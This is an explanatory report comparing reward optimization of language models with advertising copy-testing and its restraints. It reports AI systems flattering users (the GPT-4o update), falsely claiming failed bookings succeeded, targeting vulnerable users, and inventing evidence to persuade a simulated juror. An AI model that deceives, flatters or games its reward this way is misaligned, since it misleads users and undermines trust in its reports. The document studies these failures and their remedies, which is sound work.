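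Prediction 2 was that drift would be larger where answers are hard to check. The judges' choices fit this well. Both people and the Claude 2 reward model were more likely to prefer a false answer when the misconception was harder to recognize. The story experiments also fit, because accuracy rose substantially only when the reward model could compare the answer with the story.

Comparing the two tasks gives only weak evidence, because they used different models, judges, time limits and rewards. Approval outran accuracy by more for programs, which judges could run, than for stories, and this goes against the prediction. But approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points for stories and 18 for programs, which fits the prediction. A fair test would train one model on both easily checked and hard-to-check questions, using the same raters.

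## What happens when the reward is users' approval, clicks or changed minds?

Paid raters follow instructions and have little at stake in the answers they judge. Some developers instead base the reward on the reactions of an audience more like an advertiser's, such as users who like an answer, people who click on an ad, or a listener whose opinion the model has to change.

### An update that users preferred

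On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. The new version flattered people. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

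OpenAI had tested the update much as an advertiser tests a letter. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the process. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some of ChatGPT's users. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

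The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Managers had to weigh the team's impression against good scores and a favorable A/B test, and they decided to release HH.

HH also won on daily return visits, the closest thing a chatbot has to repeat orders, so counting them did not prevent this. People who enjoy praise have a reason to come back whether or not they deserve it, and, like the sweepstakes customers, they may never find out the truth.

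A longer test might have gone differently, since users may tire of flattery, as Upworthy's readers seem to have tired of its headlines. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* gives the length of the A/B test or the size of HH's lead, so we can't tell how close the decision was.

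The public reaction was much worse than the test had suggested. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. They may also have noticed something that was hard to see in a single conversation. If ChatGPT tells you that your idea is brilliant, you don't know that it is telling everyone else the same thing until people compare their conversations.

It is less clear how much of the flattery came from the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the problem, with users' ratings "likely amplifying" it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not published results for the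 same update trained without the ratings. The incident is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can win an A/B test, but weaker evidence that users' ratings made it sycophantic.

Returning to an earlier version did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI restored GG, the version from late March, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. Similarly, an advertiser who withdraws the tenth winning letter and mails the ninth keeps any exaggeration that built up over the first nine rounds.

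OpenAI also lost some approval when it reduced the flattery. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

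### A warning from simulated users

The year before the update, Williams and colleagues trained a model only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small Llama 3 model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other models to play the users. After each round, they trained the model toward the conversations those users had liked, then collected new ones. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

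In one task, a booking failed without the user seeing the error, and admitting the failure usually earned the model a bad rating. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to carry on as if nothing had happened and ask for more details. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, which it could do without saying anything false, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

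In another task, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users respond well to encouragement, and gave that 2% background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An ordinary A/B test would have trouble detecting this. If the vulnerable 2% started giving a thumbs-up 90% of the time instead of 50%, and nobody else's ratings changed, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and the other 98% would have no reason to complain. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

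The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they concede that some of the situations are unrealistic. Their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Ratings were the only reward in the experiment, and the behavior clearly followed from them, which can't be said of the GPT-4o incident.

### Training on clicks

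Meta's AdLlama is closer to a copy test, because its reward came from clicks on real advertisements. Facebook already let advertisers run several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues paired texts from these past ads and marked the one in each pair with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on the pairs, as other developers do with raters' choices.

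They then trained a language model to raise the average of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − α × length(y)

The first two terms are the score and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF. The last term is new and subtracts α (alpha) points for every extra piece of text. Jiang and colleagues added it because the model tended to write overly long ads. Perhaps longer ads had attracted more clicks, or the reward model had wrongly learned that they would. Either would fit Prediction 1, on easily added features, but the model may also have been wordy to begin with.

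Between February and April 2024, Meta ran a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers. They typed in an ad, and a model suggested variations that they could use, edit or ignore. Half of the advertisers got suggestions from AdLlama, and the other half from a model that had only learned to imitate well-written ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The data are consistent with a relative gain of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

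Some of the gain may have come from more text variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations, compared with 16.8 for the others, although both groups made about the same number of ads. Meta's system shows the best-performing variations more often, so having more to choose from could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure purchases or whether the ads were truthful. They describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are much rarer and therefore a far noisier measure. AdLlama might have attracted clicks by describing products more clearly or by promising more than the products delivered, and the click-through rate doesn't show which.

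Two features of the project limited the room for exaggeration. An advertiser, who presumably knew the product, had to approve every text, and the training used a single batch of past ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn from the results of its own ads over many rounds. If bigger claims attract more clicks, claims could grow from round to round, as the fuel-saving claim did with each new control.

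Alibaba has done something similar with product titles on its shopping sites. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, generated a million titles for 200,000 products and tested them against titles written by people. They ran two copies of the whole test in parallel and halved the weight of a result if the same title didn't win both times, a sensible guard against lucky winners. Luck was a serious problem when titles had few views. A model trained on titles with no more than 100 views picked the winner of a well-measured pair only 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on titles with more than 500 views.

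Titles from a model that was prompted but not trained on clicks got nearly 10% fewer clicks than human-written titles. Titles from the company's click-trained model got 1.11% more clicks than the human-written ones across the platform, and revenue per thousand displays rose by 1.02%. A platform that charges sellers by the click earns more whenever clicks rise, so the extra revenue doesn't necessarily mean that shoppers bought more.

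The Alibaba team says the old titles were often stuffed with keywords and hard to read, and the new ones were concise. If so, at least part of the improvement came from clearer writing. This is the same kind of gain as from replacing "repair cars" with "fix cars", and it needn't make a title less accurate.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training makes messages less truthful by comparing each message with the source text the model had been given. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and were told to stay faithful to the source.

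The setup resembles a split-run test. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

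They then had GPT-4o look for faults in messages about new sources. The table shows how often it found them.

| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Speech adds a figure not in the source | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
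| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Speech uses populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Post adds a figure not in the source | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Relative percentages make some of these changes look larger than they are. The rise from 0.91% to 1.43% in the first row is a 57% increase, but with 1,024 products in the test, it means about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. That version of Qwen also hardly sold better than the untrained model, winning 50.08% of their contests, so its result isn't evidence that misrepresentation increases sales.

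The change in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to attribute to chance. Posts with an added number rose from about 17 to 49, and the trained model won 57.5% of its contests. In one post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the trained model wrote that 80 people died, while the source article reported at least 78 deaths. The check counted only added numbers, so it would have missed false claims without numbers.

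Llama's posts changed in the opposite direction. The number with an added figure fell from about 80 to 57, and the audience liked the posts slightly more. Competing for approval therefore didn't always make the models less accurate, even within one experiment.

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version with the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose by only about 6%.

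El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales pitches increased again. Added figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly. So the results for tone held up better than those for invented figures. The evidence from advertising is also strongest on tone and weakest on false claims.

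38 people compared 49 pairs of product descriptions. Each pair had one description by Llama before training and one by the version that also learned from comments. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the model's 55.9% with simulated shoppers, though the participants weren't spending any money.

The human test shows that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but it is weak evidence on whether people fell for false claims. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.6% of that model's pitches, so we would expect one or two among the 49. People must have preferred the other descriptions for different reasons. If misrepresentation increased, it was probably a side effect of a livelier style rather than the main source of the extra sales.

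### Changing a juror's mind

The largest rise in false claims comes from a simulated courtroom in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The simulation used records of more than 1,200 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model in training played the prosecutor. It got a numbered list of evidence and had three rounds to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. After each round, the juror gave a probability of guilt. The reward was almost entirely the change in this probability, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

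A stubborn juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. The untrained prosecutors raised it by 37 or 49 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, but they also went from about one invented claim per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, one model cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and surveillance video from a pub, although the theft happened decades before pubs had cameras.

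The juror had little chance of catching these inventions, because it had been told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. Every invented fact was therefore a credence claim that the juror had to take on trust. A real court would have a defense lawyer and could ask to see the note. Six invented claims per case is better read as a result for an audience that can't check anything than as a forecast for ordinary chatbots.

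The habit carried over to situations outside the training. When the same models tried to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, they made up substantially more false information than before. With an easier juror, who started at 50%, they used false information in 73% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the stubborn juror. If that difference holds more widely, skeptical audiences who can't tell which claims are false could push models toward stronger claims.

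Some honest tactics were also linked to persuasion. Wei and colleagues classified the tactics in 8,800 arguments and measured which ones accompanied larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the strength of the case and for differences between the models and their instructions. The tactics most strongly linked to success included distorting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing facts, but also some that the researchers counted as legitimate, such as logical argument. These are correlations, so they can't show that any particular tactic changed the juror's mind.

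Still, they raise the question of why the models didn't just get better at arguing honestly. One likely reason is that the evidence in each case was fixed, like the soap in a copy test. A model acting as prosecutor can arrange ten facts in only so many ways, but it can invent any number of others, and the reward was the same whether it arranged facts or invented them.

The models may not have recognized all of these claims as false. Wei and colleagues took sets of 100 invented claims and asked models from different stages of training whether each claim about the case was accurate. Models from later in training wrongly accepted more claims from the same set. They also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while still acting as prosecutor.

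This matters because deliberate lying and honest error need different remedies. It also shows that training can select false claims without any intention to deceive, much as manufacturers in Hopkins's day kept selling products with claims they mistakenly believed.

### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive 19 AI models were on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people took part, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

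Training models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and telling them how to persuade increased it by as much as 27%. In one form of training, a reward model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that reply. This is a copy test repeated at every turn of a conversation, with the reward model's predictions replacing the audience's responses.

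The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The persuasive models worked largely by putting more information into the conversation, and a model that makes more claims may end up including less reliable ones. People may therefore have been responding to the amount of information, rather than finding false claims more convincing than true ones. If so, the old mail-order motto about telling more also applies to chatbots.

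This is stronger evidence of how real audiences respond than the courtroom experiment. But the models were built to persuade people on political questions, so it doesn't show that training a general assistant on users' approval has the same effect.

### How the next three predictions fare

The evidence is hard to combine because the studies with real audiences mostly measured how people responded, while those that checked accuracy mostly used simulated audiences.

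| Case | Who responded | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Real users | Preference, ratings and return visits |
| AdLlama | Real users | Clicks |
| Alibaba's titles | Real shoppers | Clicks and revenue |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real participants | Changes of opinion and accuracy |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences, with a small human check | Choices and faults in the messages |
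| Wei and colleagues | Simulated jurors | Changes of belief and invented claims |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Ratings and harmful behavior |

Prediction 3 was that models would drift more when trained on users' approval than when trained on instructed raters' judgments. The GPT-4o incident fits this prediction, since OpenAI says its main reward had been limiting sycophancy until the update weakened that reward's influence. But no one has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. OpenAI could partly test the prediction by retraining the April update without users' ratings and comparing the two versions. For now, the prediction is plausible, but the best evidence for it is a single incident in which several things changed at once.

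Prediction 4, that telling a model to be truthful would not stop the drift, has the most direct support. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to their sources, and Wei and colleagues told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. Faults still increased in most of El and Zou's comparisons and in every courtroom run that rewarded belief change alone. Even a detailed list of forbidden tactics lost much of its effect as that courtroom training went on. But all of this evidence comes from small models and simulated audiences. Llama's social media posts also became more accurate under the same kind of instruction, so the drift isn't inevitable.

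Prediction 5 was that selective emphasis would appear before outright falsehood. The courtroom experiment can't settle this, because choosing which evidence to reveal was part of the prosecutor's job and the researchers didn't count omissions as a fault. But it offers some evidence against the idea that falsehood comes late, since the untrained models already invented about one claim per case and the number rose steeply within 100 training steps.

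Still, there are good reasons to expect selective emphasis to work. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models to persuade by choosing what information to reveal. They built on an economic theory in which revealing part of the truth often persuades better than revealing all or none of it, even if the audience is rational and knows the speaker is being selective.

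Suppose a seller has 100 products, 30 of them good, and customers will buy a product only if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the seller reveals nothing, nobody buys. If a strict test identifies exactly the good products, the seller sells 30. But the seller could choose a lenient test that passes all 30 good products and 30 of the bad ones. Half the products that pass are good, so customers will buy all 60 even if they know how lenient the test is.

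The claim "passed the test" is true every time, and the seller has doubled its sales. A model rewarded for sales could do well by choosing facts this way, and a check for false statements would find nothing wrong. It is unclear whether models usually find this strategy before they start inventing facts, because most of these experiments tested much more thoroughly for false claims than for omissions.

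## What restrained exaggeration in advertising, and does the equivalent work on models?

Readers' disbelief limits how far a tested advertisement can exaggerate, but readers may still believe a large exaggeration. Advertisers have also faced limits from outside the test. A regulator can demand proof of a claim, a publisher can refuse to print it, and a court can make the advertiser pay damages for it. A firm can also restrain itself by measuring response over a longer period. Each of these restraints has a rough counterpart for AI models.

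| Restraint | In advertising | Closest counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before publication | Advertisers need evidence before a claim runs | Rewards that depend on a check, and penalties for misleading tactics |
| Longer measurement | Platforms track users for months | Raters judge an answer after seeing how it turned out |
| Gatekeepers | Publishers refuse ads, and platforms show some posts less | Leaderboards adjust for length and style, and companies block releases |
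| Liability | Sellers pay for deceptive claims | Regulators investigate AI companies |

### Proof before publication

In the early 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began requiring advertisers to have proof of their claims in advance. The FTC (1984) reaffirmed in a policy statement that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim, such as "cuts fuel use by 10%", before the advertisement runs. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. When an advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the FTC decides how much is needed by weighing the harm a false claim would do against the benefit of a true one and the cost of proving it, and by considering how much evidence experts in the field would want.

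An advertiser can break this rule even if its claim is true. If a laboratory confirms the 10% figure a year later, the advertiser still had no basis for it when the ad ran, although the FTC would often decide not to bring a case.

The rule limits which drafts a firm can test. If the maker of the fuel-saving device in the earlier example has evidence for only a 10% saving, no draft may claim more, and the firm has to choose between drafts on other grounds. But the rule covers only objective claims, so vague boasts remain legal and testing can still select them.

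Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, concluded that the program probably made advertising more credible. They inferred this indirectly from how much firms advertised, which media they used and how well new firms did. They presumably looked at new firms because a firm without a reputation gains most when people believe advertisements.

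Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, measured how sales changed when the FTC made companies drop particular claims. From 135 FTC cases about health claims, they chose four popular products with enough purchase records to study. Kellogg's had advertised that Frosted Mini-Wheats improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%. Dannon had claimed that its Activia yogurt relieved irregularity and its DanActive yogurt drink helped people avoid colds and flu. The maker of Airborne, a supplement, had claimed it fought colds.

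Monthly revenue from the four products fell by 12% to 67% after the FTC's orders. Their prices hardly changed, and the companies kept advertising at about their usual level. Sales of comparable products that shoppers were unlikely to buy instead, such as hot oatmeal in the case of the breakfast cereal, did not drop significantly.

This field evidence that false claims sell is better than the studies of invented "was" prices, because the claims stopped on a known date and the products stayed the same. However, each order brought news coverage, so some buyers may have left because they read that the company had misled them, rather than because the claim had disappeared from the box. Rao and Wang measured the combined effect.

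Sales of Frosted Mini-Wheats fell most among households that had not bought the cereal before the claim began, while loyal buyers largely stayed. The company's regular customers were therefore a poor check on its honesty. Parents can't easily tell whether a cereal has made their child 20% more attentive, even if the child eats it often.

The companies adapted by weakening their wording. Dannon's website stopped saying that clinical studies had shown Activia's benefits, but otherwise presented the yogurt in much the same way. Kellogg's brought back one commercial with the same pictures and a more modest voiceover. Sellers have many ways to hint at proof. Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising* has separate categories for advertisements that misleadingly demonstrate proof, that cite proof, and that cite evidence falling short of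 proof.

The FTC's order against Dannon also dealt with omission. Dannon could advertise Activia's digestive benefits if it clearly stated that people needed three servings a day, or if it had reliable scientific evidence for the claim. With that disclosure, someone who bought one pot a week would at least know that this was not enough.

### What does proof cost, and who polices the rest?

Requiring proof costs both the regulator and advertisers money. The FTC used to demand evidence from whole industries at once, but in 1984 it said that this had been costly and had brought little or no benefit over pursuing companies one at a time. Since then it has requested evidence from individual firms, so most advertisements are never checked.

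A strict rule may also keep true claims out of advertisements. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of health advertising for cereal. It argues that the information would have done little harm if wrong, and that the public gained enormously because it was apparently right. The think tank is arguing for lighter regulation, but its point about the harm of strict rules is sound, since a cereal maker that has to wait for conclusive trials may say nothing about fiber for ten years. The FTC's test already weighs the benefits of a true claim, so the disagreement is mainly about how much proof the FTC demands in practice.

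Honest firms sometimes want more policing because they lose customers to dishonest ones. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI) describes supplement companies that followed the law but had to compete with "off-the-wall claims". In 2006 their trade association began looking for a way to protect consumers and the industry's reputation. *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising* (Engle, 2023) describes how the advertising industry's own review program works alongside the government to promote truthful health claims. Measuring the program's effect would require comparing the accuracy of supplement advertisements with and without it. Approval from such a program does not protect a firm from the FTC, which makes its own judgment.

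### Rewards that depend on a check

A model developer can require proof by rewarding answers that pass a check instead of answers that people like. Software can compare the model's answer to a sum with the right one, or run a program the model has written. In Wen and colleagues' control run, this kind of reward prevented much of the rise in approval of wrong answers.

Automated checking is stricter than the FTC's rule in one respect, because software can check every answer while the FTC investigates only a few advertisers. But it works only where someone can write the check, and software can't easily confirm that advice about a difficult boss was good. Developers also have to test thoroughly, since a model rewarded for passing two simple tests may write programs that fail other tests.

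When there is no answer key, a developer can instead penalize misleading tactics. Wei and colleagues tried this and several other remedies in their simulated courtroom, where training a prosecutor only to change a juror's mind had sharply increased invented evidence. They classed 31 tactics as acceptable and 11 as unacceptable. The unacceptable ones included distortions, such as false information, and coercion, such as threats or pressing the juror to update a belief.

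To reduce unacceptable tactics, Wei and colleagues tried describing all 42 tactics in the prosecutor's instructions. They also tried first training the prosecutor on arguments in which an automated judge had found no unacceptable tactics, written either by the same model or by a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini. Together, the instructions and the stronger model's examples initially cut unacceptable tactics by 45% in the smaller of the two models and 16% in the larger. But most of the benefit wore off once the researchers began rewarding changes in the juror's belief. The models used the forbidden tactics even though their written reasoning showed that they could identify them.

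The penalty changed the reward itself, which became approximately

change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of unacceptable tactic used

The formula measures belief from 0 to 1 and subtracts 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable tactic, so using one kind cancels a gain of 30 percentage points in the juror's belief. Using three kinds would cancel the entire 0.9 gained by moving the stubborn juror from 10% to certainty.

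The table shows the results after 200 steps of training with the penalty. Both versions had the full description of tactics in their instructions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in unacceptable tactics, penalty without examples | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Fall in unacceptable tactics, penalty with the stronger model's examples | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Gain in persuasiveness, penalty without examples | 27.3% | 26.0% |
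| Gain in persuasiveness, penalty with the stronger model's examples | 31.0% | 48.5% |

The combination of instructions, examples and penalty did best on both measures. The examples probably helped by showing the model arguments that were both effective and acceptable, which it might not have produced on its own. The models' own clean examples made little difference in the end.

The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. From slightly different starting points, training on belief change alone had raised persuasiveness by about 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger. A company that wanted the most persuasive model would therefore have to give up some persuasiveness to get a more honest one, as Kellogg's did when it stopped making its claim.

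Most of the models' improvement came from less coercion, while distortion was harder to remove. Once a prosecutor had used false information in a case, inventing more facts added no penalty, which may help explain the difference.

To teach the models to recognize their own inventions, Wei and colleagues trained them on true and false statements about the evidence, including false ones that differed from a true one by a single detail. The models learned to identify inventions almost perfectly but used nearly as many unacceptable tactics as before. Training still rewarded them for changing the juror's mind, however they did it. At Hopkins's agency, by contrast, an expert who spotted a false claim in a technical advertisement could stop the advertisement from running.

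An important weakness of these measurements is that the same AI model played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used, with no people involved. If that model missed a certain kind of distortion, the prosecutor could use it to persuade the juror without being penalized, and it would be recorded as honest in the published results. Advertisers have the same opportunity when they learn which wording a regulator overlooks. Having people check a sample of the arguments against the evidence would show how much of the improvement was real.

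### How Google measured what bad ads cost

A short test can miss what customers learn from experience. Google studied this in its search advertising and found that people became less willing to click on any ad after seeing poor ones, an effect it called ads blindness.

If clicks fall in the third month of an ordinary A/B test, users may have learned to ignore ads, or the change under test may work differently in that season. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated them. For several months, one group of users saw the existing ads and another saw the new version. Google then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

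This gives an answer only at the end. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers added a third group that saw the new version but had different members each day. These people had spent nearly all their time with the existing ads, so they reacted as newcomers. Comparing them with people who had seen the new version for weeks showed how much the long-term viewers had learned so far.

The researchers tested ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the invented example below, a site shows more ads and immediately gets 8% more clicks, but its users gradually become 12% less willing to click.

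| Time since the change | Clicks compared with before |
|---|---|
| First day | +8% |
| 2 weeks | +5% |
| 8 weeks | 0% |
| 3 months | −2% |
| Eventually | −5% |

A two-week test would find a clear success, and the site would adopt a change that loses clicks in the long run.

Three-month studies were too expensive to run for every decision, and even Google ended up with only a few results to learn from. The researchers used those results to build a model that predicted long-term effects from things they could measure immediately. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the long-term effect depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. The prediction is still a proxy, but the researchers had checked it against long-term behavior.

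In 2011 Google changed the auction that ranks its ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. In the earlier example of two shoe shops, the fraudulent ad was worth $3 more to the platform per thousand displays. Under a rule like Google's, the honest shop would win if those displays lost the platform more than $3 in revenue from later clicks. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for users and for the business.

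The learning effect is one of the better-measured results on what restrained advertising, although Google was studying its own product. It doesn't show how much users were responding to exaggeration in particular, because an ad can also put them off by being irrelevant or leading to a slow page. The researchers also found the effects of changing the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changing the ads.

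Google had an unusual incentive to limit poor ads because it ran the whole page. When users learned from a poor ad to ignore ads, Google lost future clicks on every other ad as well. A single advertiser bears only a small part of the harm it causes, like the political campaigns whose emails exhausted the supporters of other causes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Random*, an eye-tracking study of web search, found that when ad quality varied unpredictably, people paid little attention even to the good ads. A single advertiser would miss most of this harm even if it measured its results for longer.

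### Judging advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues added an equivalent of refunds to an experiment in which they trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from simulated customers. The customers rated one version at the end of the conversation, and the other only after making a decision and finding out whether the product had the required feature.

Language models simulated both the customers in training and what happened after the purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulation of the outcome can still work, provided the simulator isn't given the conversation. The assistant then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is, because its sales talk can't influence the simulated outcome.

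As an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse. In one case, this assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The assistant trained on later ratings said that none of the televisions had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both assistants on 200 people, who were given a requirement and a choice of products. A decision scored −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if they bought a suitable product.

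| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the outcome, people rated the more honest assistant 0.05 points lower than the other, a difference well within the range of chance. An ordinary A/B test based on those ratings could easily have chosen the worse assistant, whose users would, on average, have done better to buy nothing.

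Training on later ratings also helped on a few questions outside shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, the version trained on later ratings scored 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model. Differences on a test of sycophancy were smaller but in the same direction.

Unlike most proposed remedies, this one has a measured effect on people. But the experiment used small models and hypothetical products, and participants learned the outcome within minutes. The method also needs someone to know the outcome, and in the experiment the researchers had a complete table of product features. A simulator has no such table for the effects of a supplement or of leaving a job. If it predicts that the supplement works, as the rater wrongly believes, it will reward the same false claim. Hindsight helps most with claims that buyers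 could eventually check, and least with credence claims.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time. A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but would then have to act on small counts that arrive late, as direct-mail advertisers did.

### Gatekeepers

A publisher can stop a false claim that would have won a test, and some magazines refused whole categories of advertising. The *Ladies' Home Journal* stopped accepting patent-medicine advertisements in 1892. The makers could still advertise elsewhere, and by the early 1900s they were putting clauses in newspaper contracts that canceled the deal if the state passed a law against their products, which gave newspapers a reason to oppose such laws. Refusal changed what appeared in one magazine, but people have mostly assumed, rather than measured,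 that it reduced false claims overall.

Facebook had far more control over what its users saw. In August 2014 it announced that it would measure how long people stayed on an article after clicking, and show a link less often if most of them came straight back. In 2016 it added software that recognized clickbait headlines by their wording. To train it, Facebook's staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information or exaggerated. Pages that regularly posted such headlines then appeared lower in people's feeds.

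The 2014 rule is harder to evade than the 2016 rule, because a publisher has to satisfy readers to keep them on the page but can get around the 2016 rule by finding new phrases. The software behind the 2016 rule will also demote some honest headlines that use familiar clickbait wording. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either rule achieved, since Upworthy's readers were already losing interest in the style before Facebook acted.

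Chatbot leaderboards use a similar correction. Chatbot Arena introduced rankings in 2024 that adjust for length and formatting. In simplified form, the adjustment adds a term to the formula for predicting which answer people prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + γ × d)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are overall scores for two chatbots, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ (gamma) is the estimated effect of length on people's choices. The leaderboard then ranks chatbots by r alone.

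Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its contests with B, a gap of about 0.41 in their scores. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length accounts for 0.25 of the gap, 0.16 remains. A should then win about 54% of contests between answers of equal length. When Chatbot Arena first made this adjustment, some small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The correction reduces the reward for padding, but it can also take away credit that a chatbot deserves, since users may have preferred a longer answer because it covered a dangerous side effect. Like the adjustments in the Upworthy studies, this one covers only the features someone thought to measure, so a developer who wants a high ranking could shorten its chatbot's answers and make them more flattering. The adjusted score also still depends on what users prefer, so a concise wrong answer can do well.

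These corrections change how people compare finished models. A developer can also use the same idea during training, as Meta did when it subtracted points for longer ads, which changes what the model learns to write.

### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI changed how it approves models for release after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it had released despite some testers' doubts. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model.

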